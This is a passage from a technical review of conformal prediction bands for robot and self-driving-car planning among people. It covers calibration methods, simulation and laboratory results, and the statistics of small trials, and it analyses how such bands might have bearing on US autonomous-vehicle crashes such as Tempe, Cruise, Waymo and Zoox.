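next radius = (1 − γ) × current radius + γ × newly calibrated radius,

with γ between 0.8 and 0.9 in the main tests. Each round of calibration uses 250 new trajectories, and the process stops when the radii barely change.

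Binny and Dixit prove that the bands settle if the reaction is weak enough. Suppose that changing the radius by one metre shifts the others' paths by at most *a* metres on average, and that shifting the paths by one metre changes the calibrated radius by at most *b* metres. The process converges to a single solution if *a* × *b* is less than 1. If the product is 0.5, for example, each round without smoothing at least halves the remaining gap to that solution. The crossing example fails this condition because changing the radius by 2.5 metres changes the required radius by another 2.5 metres.

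They tested the method on simulated vehicles that start on a circle and have to cross it within 30 seconds. Only one vehicle used prediction bands in the two-vehicle tests, while all of them did in the three-vehicle tests. The table shows the results of 200 test runs for each method. One version of the method also retrains the predictor in every round.

| Method | Misses, two vehicles (15% allowed) | Collisions | Success | Misses, three vehicles (10% allowed) | Collisions | Success |
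|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

With a single calibration, the band was so wide in the two-vehicle test that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other until time ran out. In the three-vehicle test, it was much too narrow.

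In their abstract, Binny and Dixit report that success rates improved by up to 9.6 per cent. This is the relative increase with three vehicles, where the rate rose 8.5 percentage points, from 88.5 to 97.0 per cent, and it required retraining the predictor. Repeated calibration alone brought the miss rate close to the target but slightly lowered the success rate. When they ran that version for longer, its bands started to change again, which they take as a sign that the solution is unstable. With two vehicles, the gain came entirely from fewer deadlocks, while collisions rose from none to one or three in 200 runs.

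The safety guarantee applies only once the bands have settled. In the two-vehicle test without retraining, 42.5 per cent of runs ended in a collision before the first band was in use. The first band prevented all collisions, but it was so wide that only 0.2 per cent of forecast errors exceeded it. With the next, narrower band, 6.5 per cent of runs ended in a collision. On a real street, some of those collisions would be with people. The simulated vehicles used MPC to avoid one another, so the tests do not show whether bands would settle among pedestrians.

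### A margin for the reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every round to be safe, including those before the bands settle. Let r be the current radius and q the radius calibrated on recordings of people reacting to the current plan. Changing the radius to r′ will change the plan, and people will move differently. The sensitivity κ is the most that anyone's path can shift, in metres, for each metre of change in the radius. Forecast errors can then grow by at most κ|r′ − r|, so the new band is wide enough if

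r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

For κ below 1, the smallest radius that meets this condition is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r,

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

Suppose the current radius is 2 metres, the newly calibrated radius is 0.8 metres and the sensitivity is 0.3. The next radius is then (0.8 + 0.3 × 2)/1.3, or about 1.08 metres. This shrinks the radius by 0.92 metres, which can move people by up to 0.28 metres, so the errors could grow to 0.8 + 0.28, or 1.08 metres, which equals the new radius. Going straight to 0.8 metres would change the radius by 1.2 metres, and the errors could grow to 1.16 metres. If the calibrated radius stays at 0.8 metres, the next two updates give 0.86 and 0.81 metres.

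The guarantee holds only if the first radius is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest a radius large enough for every plan the robot is allowed to follow, but on a busy street a band that wide could leave the robot no route. They also allow a 5 per cent chance of an unlucky calibration sample in each round, so after 20 updates Boole's inequality no longer gives any assurance that every round was safe.

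In the researchers' first simulation, a car passes a pedestrian who walks at a steady pace but veers away more strongly as the car gets closer. The researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. With the margin, the band's radius settled at about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at or above the 90 per cent target. Without it, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius stabilised. The wide first band had kept the car far away, where the pedestrian hardly reacted, so the recordings gave a radius that was far too small for the next, closer pass. Bands calibrated only once had a radius of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage also fell to nearly zero.

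Low coverage is less dangerous here than it sounds, because the simulated pedestrian reacts to the car only by veering away from it. The simulation doesn't include reactions that bring a pedestrian into the car's path, such as stepping out because the car has slowed down.

In the second simulation, a quadcopter flies among five others. With the margin, the radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre and coverage stayed above 90 per cent. No collisions occurred under any of the four rules tested, including bands calibrated once and never changed. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to fly in a group where every aircraft avoids collisions, so a change in one aircraft's plan hardly affected them. The test shows that the method can shrink an overly cautious band, but it provides little evidence about whether the margin prevents collisions.

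The researchers set κ to 0.6 for the quadcopters, although their proof that the radius settles requires κ below one third. In the proof, each round multiplies the distance from the final radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), apart from sampling error. With κ = 0.6 this factor is 3, so the distance could triple. The radius settled anyway, probably because it started much too large. While the radius is shrinking, the proof gives a factor of 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 here. The safety guarantee for each round requires only κ below 1, so it still holds if 0.6 really is an upper limit on the reaction.

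### Who could measure the sensitivity?

The sensitivity is how much the planner's commands change with the radius, multiplied by how far people move in response to a change in the commands. The first factor can be unbounded. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a limit on it for convex planning problems with a single best plan, but collision avoidance is not convex. If two routes around a pedestrian are almost equally good, a slightly wider band can make the planner switch from one side to the other.

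Their formula for the second number adds up the largest possible reaction at each time step, and the result grows exponentially with the number of steps. For their own simulated pedestrian, at distances of at least 0.8 metres, the formula allows a shift of about 190 metres over five seconds for each metre per second of change in the car's velocity. Apart from small random movements, that pedestrian can walk at most 7.5 metres in that time.

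They acknowledge that the formula can be far too cautious, and suggest estimating the sensitivity from tests with different radii. This is easy in a simulator, where researchers can replay the same pedestrian with the same random choices against a different plan, but a real person crosses only once. Engineers could compare groups of people who met different plans, but this would give average reactions, and the guarantee needs a limit for the person who reacts most strongly. They would also have to test the plans near people before knowing whether the plans were safe.

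Even perfect measurements might not give a finite limit on how strongly a person's path depends on the car's speed. Suppose a person steps out if the car is slower than 7 metres per second and waits if it is faster, and the two paths end three metres apart. Testing at 6 and 8 metres per second gives a sensitivity of 1.5 metres for each metre per second of difference in speed. Testing at 6.9 and 7.1 gives 15, and the figure keeps growing as the two speeds get closer to 7 from either side.

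One way round this is to limit the change in the whole population instead of in each person. If people's thresholds are spread evenly between 4 and 10 metres per second, a car that drives 0.1 metres per second faster changes the decision of only 1.7 per cent of them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a limit of this kind in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*. They divide the possible situations, including the car's planned commands, into regions and calibrate each region separately. As with bands widened in advance, they use a lower failure probability to allow for the largest change in the error distribution within a region.

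This also lets the planner avoid the circularity. It looks up the radii for its latest plan and checks whether the plan still stays outside the bands. If it doesn't, the planner returns to the last plan that did. The planner needs a cautious plan to start from and enough recordings in every region it might use.

An earlier version shows how much computing such planners can take. *Learning-Based Conformal Tube MPC for Safe Control in Interactive Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Gao and Yin, 2025) used 90 regions and worked out where the pedestrian could go in response to each candidate plan. Looking 20 steps ahead, the car succeeded in 98.6 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 75.9 per cent without bands. But each decision took 6.9 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels more than 100 metres.

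The 2026 planner needs only about a tenth of a second, or about one control step. In 200 simulated drives past one, five or nine pedestrians, it succeeded 99.5 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 to 97 per cent for adaptive bands. With a second car model that included wind resistance, both methods succeeded every time, but the new planner drove faster. The pedestrians followed a model that other researchers had checked against real-world data, but the planner was also calibrated on data from that model.

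Wang, Feng and colleagues concede that even the distribution of errors can change sharply where pedestrians switch from yielding to crossing. They would then either apply the largest local limit everywhere, which makes the planner more cautious, or use a separate limit for each region. They suggest estimating the limits from existing operational data. Such data can show how people react to the speeds and distances at which cars already pass them, but not how they would react to a new planner that brakes later or passes closer.

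## Whether bands improve safety in tests

A robot that keeps further from people, for whatever reason, will usually hit fewer of them. If bands reduce collisions in a test, the cause may be the calibration or just the extra distance. Researchers rarely make the comparison needed to separate the two.

### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should test the same planner and predictor in the same situations three times: with no allowance for forecast error, with a fixed margin, and with a calibrated band of the same average size as that margin. They should report collisions, arrivals and travel time together, because a robot that barely moves has few collisions. They should also count the runs in which the planner found no route. The frisbee study left those runs out of its success rates, which favoured the method that most often failed to find a route.

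Comparison with a fixed margin matters because split conformal prediction produces a list of radii that stay fixed once the robot starts moving. If an engineer guessed the same radii, the robot would behave the same way and be just as safe. Calibration removes the need to guess and attaches a probability to the result. To outperform a fixed margin of equal average size, a band has to be wider where the forecasts are less accurate.

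No study seems to meet the whole standard. Lindemann and colleagues designed their ORCA and CARLA simulations to check the guarantee, and left a comparison of different predictors to future work. The *SPARC* and *Safe-Ballbot* simulations come closer. In both, bands prevented most or all of the collisions that happened when the planner treated its forecasts as exact, but a well-chosen fixed margin might have prevented them too.

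### Crowd controllers trained with bands

The most detailed evidence comes from a robot that learned by trial and error to cross a simulated crowd. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 people who ignored the robot in a 12-by-12-metre area. The robot's neural-network controller receives a five-step forecast for each person and an adaptive error band around each forecast, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Training also limits how far the robot intrudes on the bands for the next two steps and on a 25-centimetre zone around each person.

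The researchers also trained versions with parts of the method removed. The table adds two versions from *SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same system. The two papers report identical main results, so they are not independent evidence. Each row averages three trained copies of the controller, tested in 1,250 runs. Travel times cover successful runs only.

| Training | Success | Collisions | Travel time | Collisions when a fifth of people walk fast |
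|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error estimates | 92.7% | 7.3% | 12.9 s | 25.8% |
| Error estimates as input | 94.1% | 5.9% | 13.4 s | 23.0% |
| Same, with a penalty for entering bands | 94.9% | 5.1% | 13.5 s | 19.5% |
| Same, with a limit on collisions | 93.8% | 5.7% | 19.9 s | 17.3% |
| Same, with a limit on entering bands | 96.9% | 2.9% | 17.5 s | 12.8% |

Giving the controller the error estimates made little difference by itself. The drop from 7.3 to 5.9 per cent could be due to chance, given only three copies of each version. The limit on entering bands had a much larger effect, but it also made trips about a third longer.

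Another of their tests shows how much of the gain depends on that extra time. Yao and colleagues loosened the limit in stages, with one trained copy per setting. At the loosest setting, trips averaged 13.0 seconds, almost the same as without error estimates, and the robot collided in 6.2 per cent of runs. Its advantage over the version without estimates shrank from 4.4 percentage points to about 1.1, which is again within the variation between copies.

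Slowness doesn't fully explain the result, however. The version with a limit on collisions was the slowest, yet it collided almost twice as often as the version with a limit on entering bands. Keeping the robot out of regions around the forecasts seems to help it learn to avoid collisions. It is unclear whether the regions had to be calibrated, because no version used circles of a fixed radius.

The case for calibration is stronger in unfamiliar crowds, because an adaptive band changes size there. When people walked in tight groups, the collision rate fell from 28.9 per cent without error estimates to 16.9 per cent with them and 5.7 per cent with the full method. Trips again took about a third longer, rising from 14.9 to 20.2 seconds, and the researchers did not repeat the test at equal speed.

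A different laboratory has since tested the same controller, in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*. In familiar crowds it succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time, which confirms the original figure. It did much worse in three new kinds of crowd, colliding in 26.8 per cent of runs when a stream of people crossed its path, 19.9 per cent when people merged into a narrow space, and 30.1 per cent when most people sped up partway through. In the first two of these new crowds, its bands' average coverage was between 73 and 85 per cent instead of 90.

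The same paper also compares two kinds of band. One controller was trained with circles and another with ellipses that stretch in the direction where recent forecasts have been worst, with everything else kept the same. The ellipses reduced collisions from 25.5 to 21.4 per cent in the crossing crowd and from 15.2 to 13.3 per cent in the merging one. With people who sped up, the change from 25.1 to 24.3 per cent was smaller than the variation between repeats. The ellipses covered 60 per cent less area than the circles and still contained people more often, so the placement of the extra room can matter as well as the amount. The paper does not include a third controller trained with fixed circles of about 33 centimetres in radius, which would have allowed a comparison at equal average area.

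### Intervals around the robot's own plan

*Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to generate a complete path for a simulated robot, and gives an interval for the score that the path is likely to earn. It is therefore not the direct test of planning with bands that its title suggests. Training also penalises a high quantile of the gap between the model's paths and an expert's, which discourages occasional very bad paths.

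In three mazes, this raised the average score from 119.5 to 125.3. In six tasks with simulated walking or running robots, it raised the average from 67.6 to 68.6, a small gain compared with the variation between runs. The score intervals became narrower in two of the three mazes and four of the six other tasks. Sun and colleagues describe better performance as a by-product that the method does not guarantee.

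The results also show that an interval gives little information about the outcomes that fall outside it. In two of the mazes, the average score is below the whole interval, which would happen if most paths did well and a few failed badly. The tests included no other moving agents and no physical robot, so they provide no evidence about collisions with people.

### Predictors trained to be calibrated

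Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested a planner with and without calibrated predictions. They trained each of four predictor designs twice, once with the usual method and once with their own, which aims for ellipses that contain the right share of positions. They connected both versions to the same MPC planner, and the robot had to cross 268 scenes built from recordings of real pedestrians in four places.

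Calibrated training lowered the collision rate in 10 of the 16 pairs, raised it in five and left one unchanged. All four predictors improved in the most crowded place, where one predictor's collision rate fell from 29 to 15 per cent. Three of the four got worse in the recordings outside a hotel. Adding up the published rates gives about 168 collisions in 1,072 runs with the usual training (15.7 per cent) and 139 with calibrated training (13.0 per cent). Even if the runs were independent, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. They are not independent, because the scenes overlap in time and the robot crosses each scene by four routes.

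In one location, calibrated training raised a predictor's average error from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, yet collisions fell from 20 to 9 per cent and travel time doubled. The robot was probably safer because it kept further away from people whose movements it could no longer predict well. A larger fixed margin might have had the same effect, so the comparison should include one.

The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers tuned the training settings for their own version but kept the published settings for the other. They argue that calibrating during training is better than adding conformal bands afterwards, which does not improve the forecasts. They may be right, but their planner test cannot show this because it does not include conformal bands.

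*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) compares conformal and Gaussian regions from the same predictor, for a robot working beside a person. On recorded human movement, the conformal regions missed the true position 0.016 per cent of the time. Their median volume was 7.6 times smaller than that of regions based on ISO 13855, an industrial safety standard that assumes a fixed top speed for the human body. In 265 billion simulated random placements, only the version with Gaussian regions failed to stay below one dangerous failure per million hours. This is good evidence that calibration can correct regions that are too small, and that calibrated regions can take up less room than worst-case ones. The evidence applies only partly to streets, because the researchers removed all movements faster than the standard's top speed.

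Recorded drives provide less evidence about safety. The tests on nuPlan, on German motorways, and in Miami and Pittsburgh measured only coverage. No planner used those bands, so the tests could not measure their effect on collisions. A planner can be run on a recorded drive, but the recorded vehicles do not react when its car brakes or changes lane.

### Physical robots among people

Yao and colleagues also ran their controller on a small wheeled robot among people on an outdoor terrace. The robot slowed down for someone about to cross its path, passed behind them, and reached its goal through a dense crowd. The paper describes only selected scenes and doesn't give the number of runs, collisions or interventions. The Illinois researchers behind the elliptical bands show their robot in a video, also without counts. Guo and colleagues don't give collision counts for CoCoNav on its four-legged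 robot either. These demonstrations show that the software runs fast enough on real hardware, but they can't show that bands prevent collisions.

Researchers have run proper trials of a related question, whether better forecasts make a robot navigate better. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) tested a self-balancing robot in a laboratory space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. The robot used the same MPC planner with three forecasting methods: a neural network that draws 20 possible futures, the same network drawing one, and the assumption that people keep their current velocity. Each method had 20 runs among three people walking normally, 10 with a person who walked straight ahead and made no effort to avoid the robot, and 10 with a person who suddenly turned back.

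With 20 futures, the network's average error was 17 to 34 per cent lower than that of the constant-velocity forecast. But how close the robot came to people and how long it took showed no statistically significant difference between the two forecasts. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the better forecasts were still not good enough for such a small space, where errors often approached a metre. With 10 or 20 runs per condition, the trial could also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Participants said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with the network.

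In a later, larger study, *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) analysed 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of participants built towers of blocks on tables in a square space 3.5 metres wide while a robot drove between the same tables. Each pair completed five trials, each with a different forecasting method. In one of the five, the robot did not perceive people at all.

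When the forecasts were more accurate, people and robot together completed slightly fewer tasks per second, and participants reported no less discomfort or workload, although they walked more smoothly. The constant-velocity forecast was the most accurate at both sites. Stratton and colleagues think average error is a poor guide to teamwork because it does not show what kind of error was made. For example, if a forecast underestimates someone's walking speed, the robot may try to pass in front of them and block their way.

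Neither trial used calibrated bands, so neither is direct evidence against them. A band covers errors in every direction, including the one that makes a robot cut in front of someone, so it might help where a lower average error did not. But bands might also have filled the room, since the average errors in the 2026 trial were around a metre and two discs of that radius would cover half of the floor. The robots moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second and the researchers did not use collisions as a measure, so the trial provides little evidence about serious accidents. It does undermine the assumption that better forecast scores, which could include better coverage, will lead to better navigation.

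### What small trials can show

Suppose a robot completes 10 runs without a collision. If the true collision rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰. The result is compatible with any p for which that probability is at least 5 per cent, so the upper limit for n runs is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 10 runs without a collision, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the collision rate is 26 per cent. A robot that collides in one run in ten would pass such a test about a third of the time. The limit falls to 9.5 per cent after 30 clean runs, 7 per cent after 40 and 3 per cent after 100. For larger numbers of runs, n, it is close to 3/n, so showing that a robot collides less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a collision.

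Comparing two planners is harder still. With 10 runs each, a result of three collisions against none would happen about one time in five even if the planners were equally safe. Five against none would be needed to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, a probability below 5 per cent. The difference in the *Safe-Ballbot* simulations, seven collisions in 30 runs against none, meets this threshold, as it would arise by chance only about one time in 100. Most differences between planners are smaller. Researchers would need about 900 runs with bands and 900 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that bands halve the collision rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent. At three and a half minutes per run, as in the trials of Stratton and colleagues, the experiment would take over 100 hours.

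Researchers can learn more from a small number of runs by measuring the closest approach, as Poddar and colleagues did, because every run then yields a measurement. But a robot can keep a larger distance on average and still have more collisions if its rare failures are worse.

Simulations make it easy to run thousands of tests, but a learned controller's results also depend on random choices made during its training. Yao and colleagues tested three trained copies of one of the older controllers in crowds with tight groups. The average collision rate was 18 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between copies. More test runs would measure each copy's collision rate more precisely, but finding out how well the training method works would require training more copies.

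### Polite pedestrians and weak rivals

Many of the simulations use ORCA to make pedestrians avoid collisions. When Poddar and colleagues tested their forecasting methods on these pedestrians before the laboratory trial, the constant-velocity forecast was more accurate than the neural network, the reverse of the trial's ranking. The simulated people often walk in perfectly straight lines, which probably explains the difference. Comparisons of predictors or bands in these simulations may therefore not hold for real people. Poddar and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that, among ORCA pedestrians, an agent that avoids nobody can be safer than one controlled by ORCA, because everyone else gets out of its way.

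Collision rates in these tests depend heavily on whether people avoid the robot. Yao and colleagues tested both cases. Their controller, trained among people who ignore the robot, collided in 2.9 per cent of runs in such a crowd and in 0.08 per cent when people avoided it. A controller trained among people who avoid the robot collided in 0.9 per cent of runs with them and in 49.5 per cent when people ignored it. When people do most of the avoiding, almost any planner looks safe, which leaves little for bands to improve. Tests in which people ignore the robot completely may overstate how much bands would help on a pavement.

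Real people seem to fall somewhere in between, and their behaviour may vary with the robot. In Stratton and colleagues' trial, participants did less to avoid the robot than it did to avoid them. In Michigan, where the robot was smaller, their movements on average made a collision slightly more likely. The researchers suspect that people found this robot easier to ignore than the 227-kilogram one in Toulouse, but the sites also differed in other ways.

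Another problem is that the researchers who propose a method usually also set up its competitors. Yao and colleagues report a success rate of 96.9 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent for the best previous controller, a relative improvement of 11.67 per cent. They tested the older controller as its developers had released it. A similar controller that they trained themselves, with a simpler reward and other changed settings but no error estimates, reached 92.7 per cent, so more than half of the improvement came from changes unrelated to conformal prediction.

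The choice of test can affect results as much as the tuning. Yao and colleagues' controller collided in 1 to 13 per cent of runs in the unfamiliar crowds they chose, but in 20 to 30 per cent in those chosen by the developers of its rival. Both sets of figures may be correct. Likewise, Dixit and colleagues' planner did much better in their own frisbee study than in the CoCoNav crowds.

Few studies report that bands made no difference. In one, Huang and colleagues found that their bands for interacting crowds improved coverage without reducing collisions, though they otherwise recommend the method. The two laboratory trials of forecasting found no clear benefit, and neither was designed to introduce a new predictor. In most of the studies that found benefits from calibration, researchers were testing new methods of their own. Their results may still be correct, since researchers tend to publish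 methods that worked. But if others tried bands, saw no improvement and did not publish, the published record overstates the average benefit.

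## Public-road crashes and what a safety case needs

Companies or federal investigators have identified a wrong forecast in at least five crashes on US roads, one of them fatal. No operator has said that its vehicles were using calibrated bands, and no investigator examined whether bands would have prevented the crashes, so we can only infer the answer from the published facts. The crashes are still a useful test because they involve situations that no researcher chose.

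These crashes also matter for the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company that wanted to rely on prediction bands would have to explain in its safety case why the bands would hold in situations like these.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second) under the control of Uber's software, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

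Uber's predictor gave each object a likely goal based on its class, and combined this with the object's past positions. It expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane, and treated an object of unknown class as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
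|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

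When the software finally identified the danger, it delayed braking for one second because Uber had been concerned about false alarms. By then it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB included the wrong forecast in its findings, but it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

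A wide enough band could have made the software brake in time. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared but took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, so stopping from 20 metres per second would have taken about 42 metres. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds beforehand. At a typical walking speed of 1.35 metres per second, Herzberg would cover 3.4 metres in that time. If the software had forecast that she would stay still, a band of that radius around the forecast would have reached towards the car's lane early enough for ordinary braking.

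It is much less clear that calibration would have produced such a radius. Most unknown objects near a road are probably stationary things like signs and debris, so a band calibrated on that class alone might have been only centimetres wide. The forecast for a bicycle would have put the band in the next lane, along the direction of traffic. A band calibrated on objects whose class had just changed would probably have been wider, because the predictor had no past positions to work with. But engineers who had noticed that problem would more likely have corrected the software than calibrated around it. After the crash, Uber changed its predictor to keep an object's past positions when the class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

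### A bus, a towed pickup and a driveway

Three driverless-taxi operators have since reported in recall filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that their software made wrong forecasts. A recall of this kind of software is a formal notice of a defect, and all three companies had already updated their vehicles when they filed.

The first crash was on 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, where a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two joined sections. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software still treated the hidden front as moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late. It hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour, according to The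 Robot Report.

A calibrated band might well have helped here, because buses often slow soon after leaving a stop. If a bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared, after two seconds it is four metres behind where a constant-speed forecast puts it. Recordings of buses in city traffic should contain many forecast errors of that size. However, the engineers would have to measure those errors against the bus's true position. Positions estimated by the same tracking software could repeat its mistake about the hidden front section, making the errors look smaller than they were.

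The second filing concerns two collisions with the same pickup. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck in the middle turning lane was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup too. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributed the collisions to an incorrect prediction of how a vehicle towed this way would move.

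Towed vehicles at such an angle are so rare that a band with 95 or even 99.9 per cent coverage could miss every one of them. An adaptive band would have had a better chance, because it widens after each miss. Waymo described the angle as persistent, so the forecasts may have been wrong repeatedly as the car approached. The second car's band would have had to adapt from the start, unless the first car had shared its errors. Shared software is a problem for any safety case that treats each vehicle's failures as independent, because one error can affect all 444 vehicles in Waymo's recall on the same day.

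In the third case, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, which Amazon owns, collided in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 with a car that had been edging towards the road from the side. Zoox explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that at more than 40 miles per hour, its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it expected the car to move forward, but the car had stopped to let it pass.

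Calibration is meant to correct overconfidence, so this looks like the best case for a band, but the benefit depends on how often drivers stopped in similar encounters. If engineers had calibrated a 95 per cent band on such encounters at similar speeds, and drivers had stopped in 20 per cent of them, the band would have had to include most of the places where a stopped car might be. The planner would then have treated those places and the road ahead of the car as occupied, and would probably have braked. A vehicle travelling at 40 miles per hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 23 metres. If drivers had stopped in only 3 per cent of encounters, a 95 per cent band could have left that outcome out.

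If the driver stopped to give way to the robotaxi, the safety argument's second premise, that the robot doesn't change how people behave, was false. Recordings of creeping cars that met slower or more hesitant vehicles than the robotaxi might then have contained too few stops.

### Braking too much

NHTSA investigators concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that hard braking by Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, such as motorcyclists, and three caused injuries.

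Zoox described two of the crashes in its recall documents. In Las Vegas in April 2024, a test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of it. Four days later in San Francisco, the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard while a motorcycle was approaching quickly from behind.

A planner that adds a band to its required distances will detect more conflicts than one that treats its forecasts as exact, so it may brake more often. But a calibrated band could be smaller than a margin engineers set by hand, in which case it would cause fewer unnecessary stops. Although the published facts do not show which would have applied to Zoox, they do show that a safety case for a car has to count the crashes that stopping causes as well as those it prevents.

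### People the robot has not detected

The third premise of the safety argument is that the robot has located the agents. This premise fails more completely when a person is hidden or the software loses track of them than it did in Tempe, where the software had at least detected something.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 miles per hour. She had minor injuries.

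Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact. It also said that its peer-reviewed model showed a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. The comparison is Waymo's own, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

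No band could have covered the girl before she appeared, but a slightly lower speed might have prevented the crash. For a car that brakes equally hard over the same distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount whatever its starting speed. This car slowed from about 17 miles per hour to 6, a fall of 17² − 6² = 253, so a car arriving at √253, or about 16 miles per hour, would have stopped just before the point of impact. The crash happened about 12 metres beyond the end of a zone with a limit of 15 miles per hour. NHTSA (2026) noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all reasons to slow down before anyone steps out.

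Software can also lose track of a person it has already detected. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that at very low speeds its software could stop detecting someone lying right next to the vehicle.

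*Predictive Semantic Safety* assigns an infinite error to missing forecasts, and the same method can account for people the sensors miss. Suppose the sensors miss 20 of 1,000 people in the calibration data. With δ = 0.05, the radius is the 951st smallest error, which is still finite. With δ = 0.01, it is the 991st, but only 980 errors are finite, so no finite band can meet the target. This avoids overstating the coverage, but it doesn't protect the 20 people, because the planner still doesn't know where they are. Engineers also need another source, such as human labelling or extra sensors, to identify the people who were missed.

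Other work calibrates the position and size of what a robot detects. In *Perceive with Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) use conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes that a detector draws around obstacles before passing them to the planner. They tested this on a four-legged robot in unfamiliar indoor spaces where nothing else moved. A robot among pedestrians would also need to allow for forecast errors.

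### Other cases from 2026, and what operators disclose

We found no 2026 recall or federal finding that blamed a crash on a wrong forecast of another road user. The closest is a recall by Avride, whose test cars carry a human operator. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation (*Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness*, 2026) into crashes in which Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid obstacles.

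Avride recalled the software of 223 vehicles in August. It said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the software could carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". The wording resembles Zoox's. Avride did not say whether the confidence was in a forecast, a detection or the plan itself, and a prediction band would help only if it was in a forecast. The company's remedy was to restrict sideways manoeuvres and block lane changes when the software identifies a possible conflict.

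Several other recalls that year had little to do with forecasting people or vehicles, so perfect prediction bands would not have addressed the problems behind them. Zoox reported that its software might not detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). Waymo's recalls included one after a car drove into a flooded road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and another about construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

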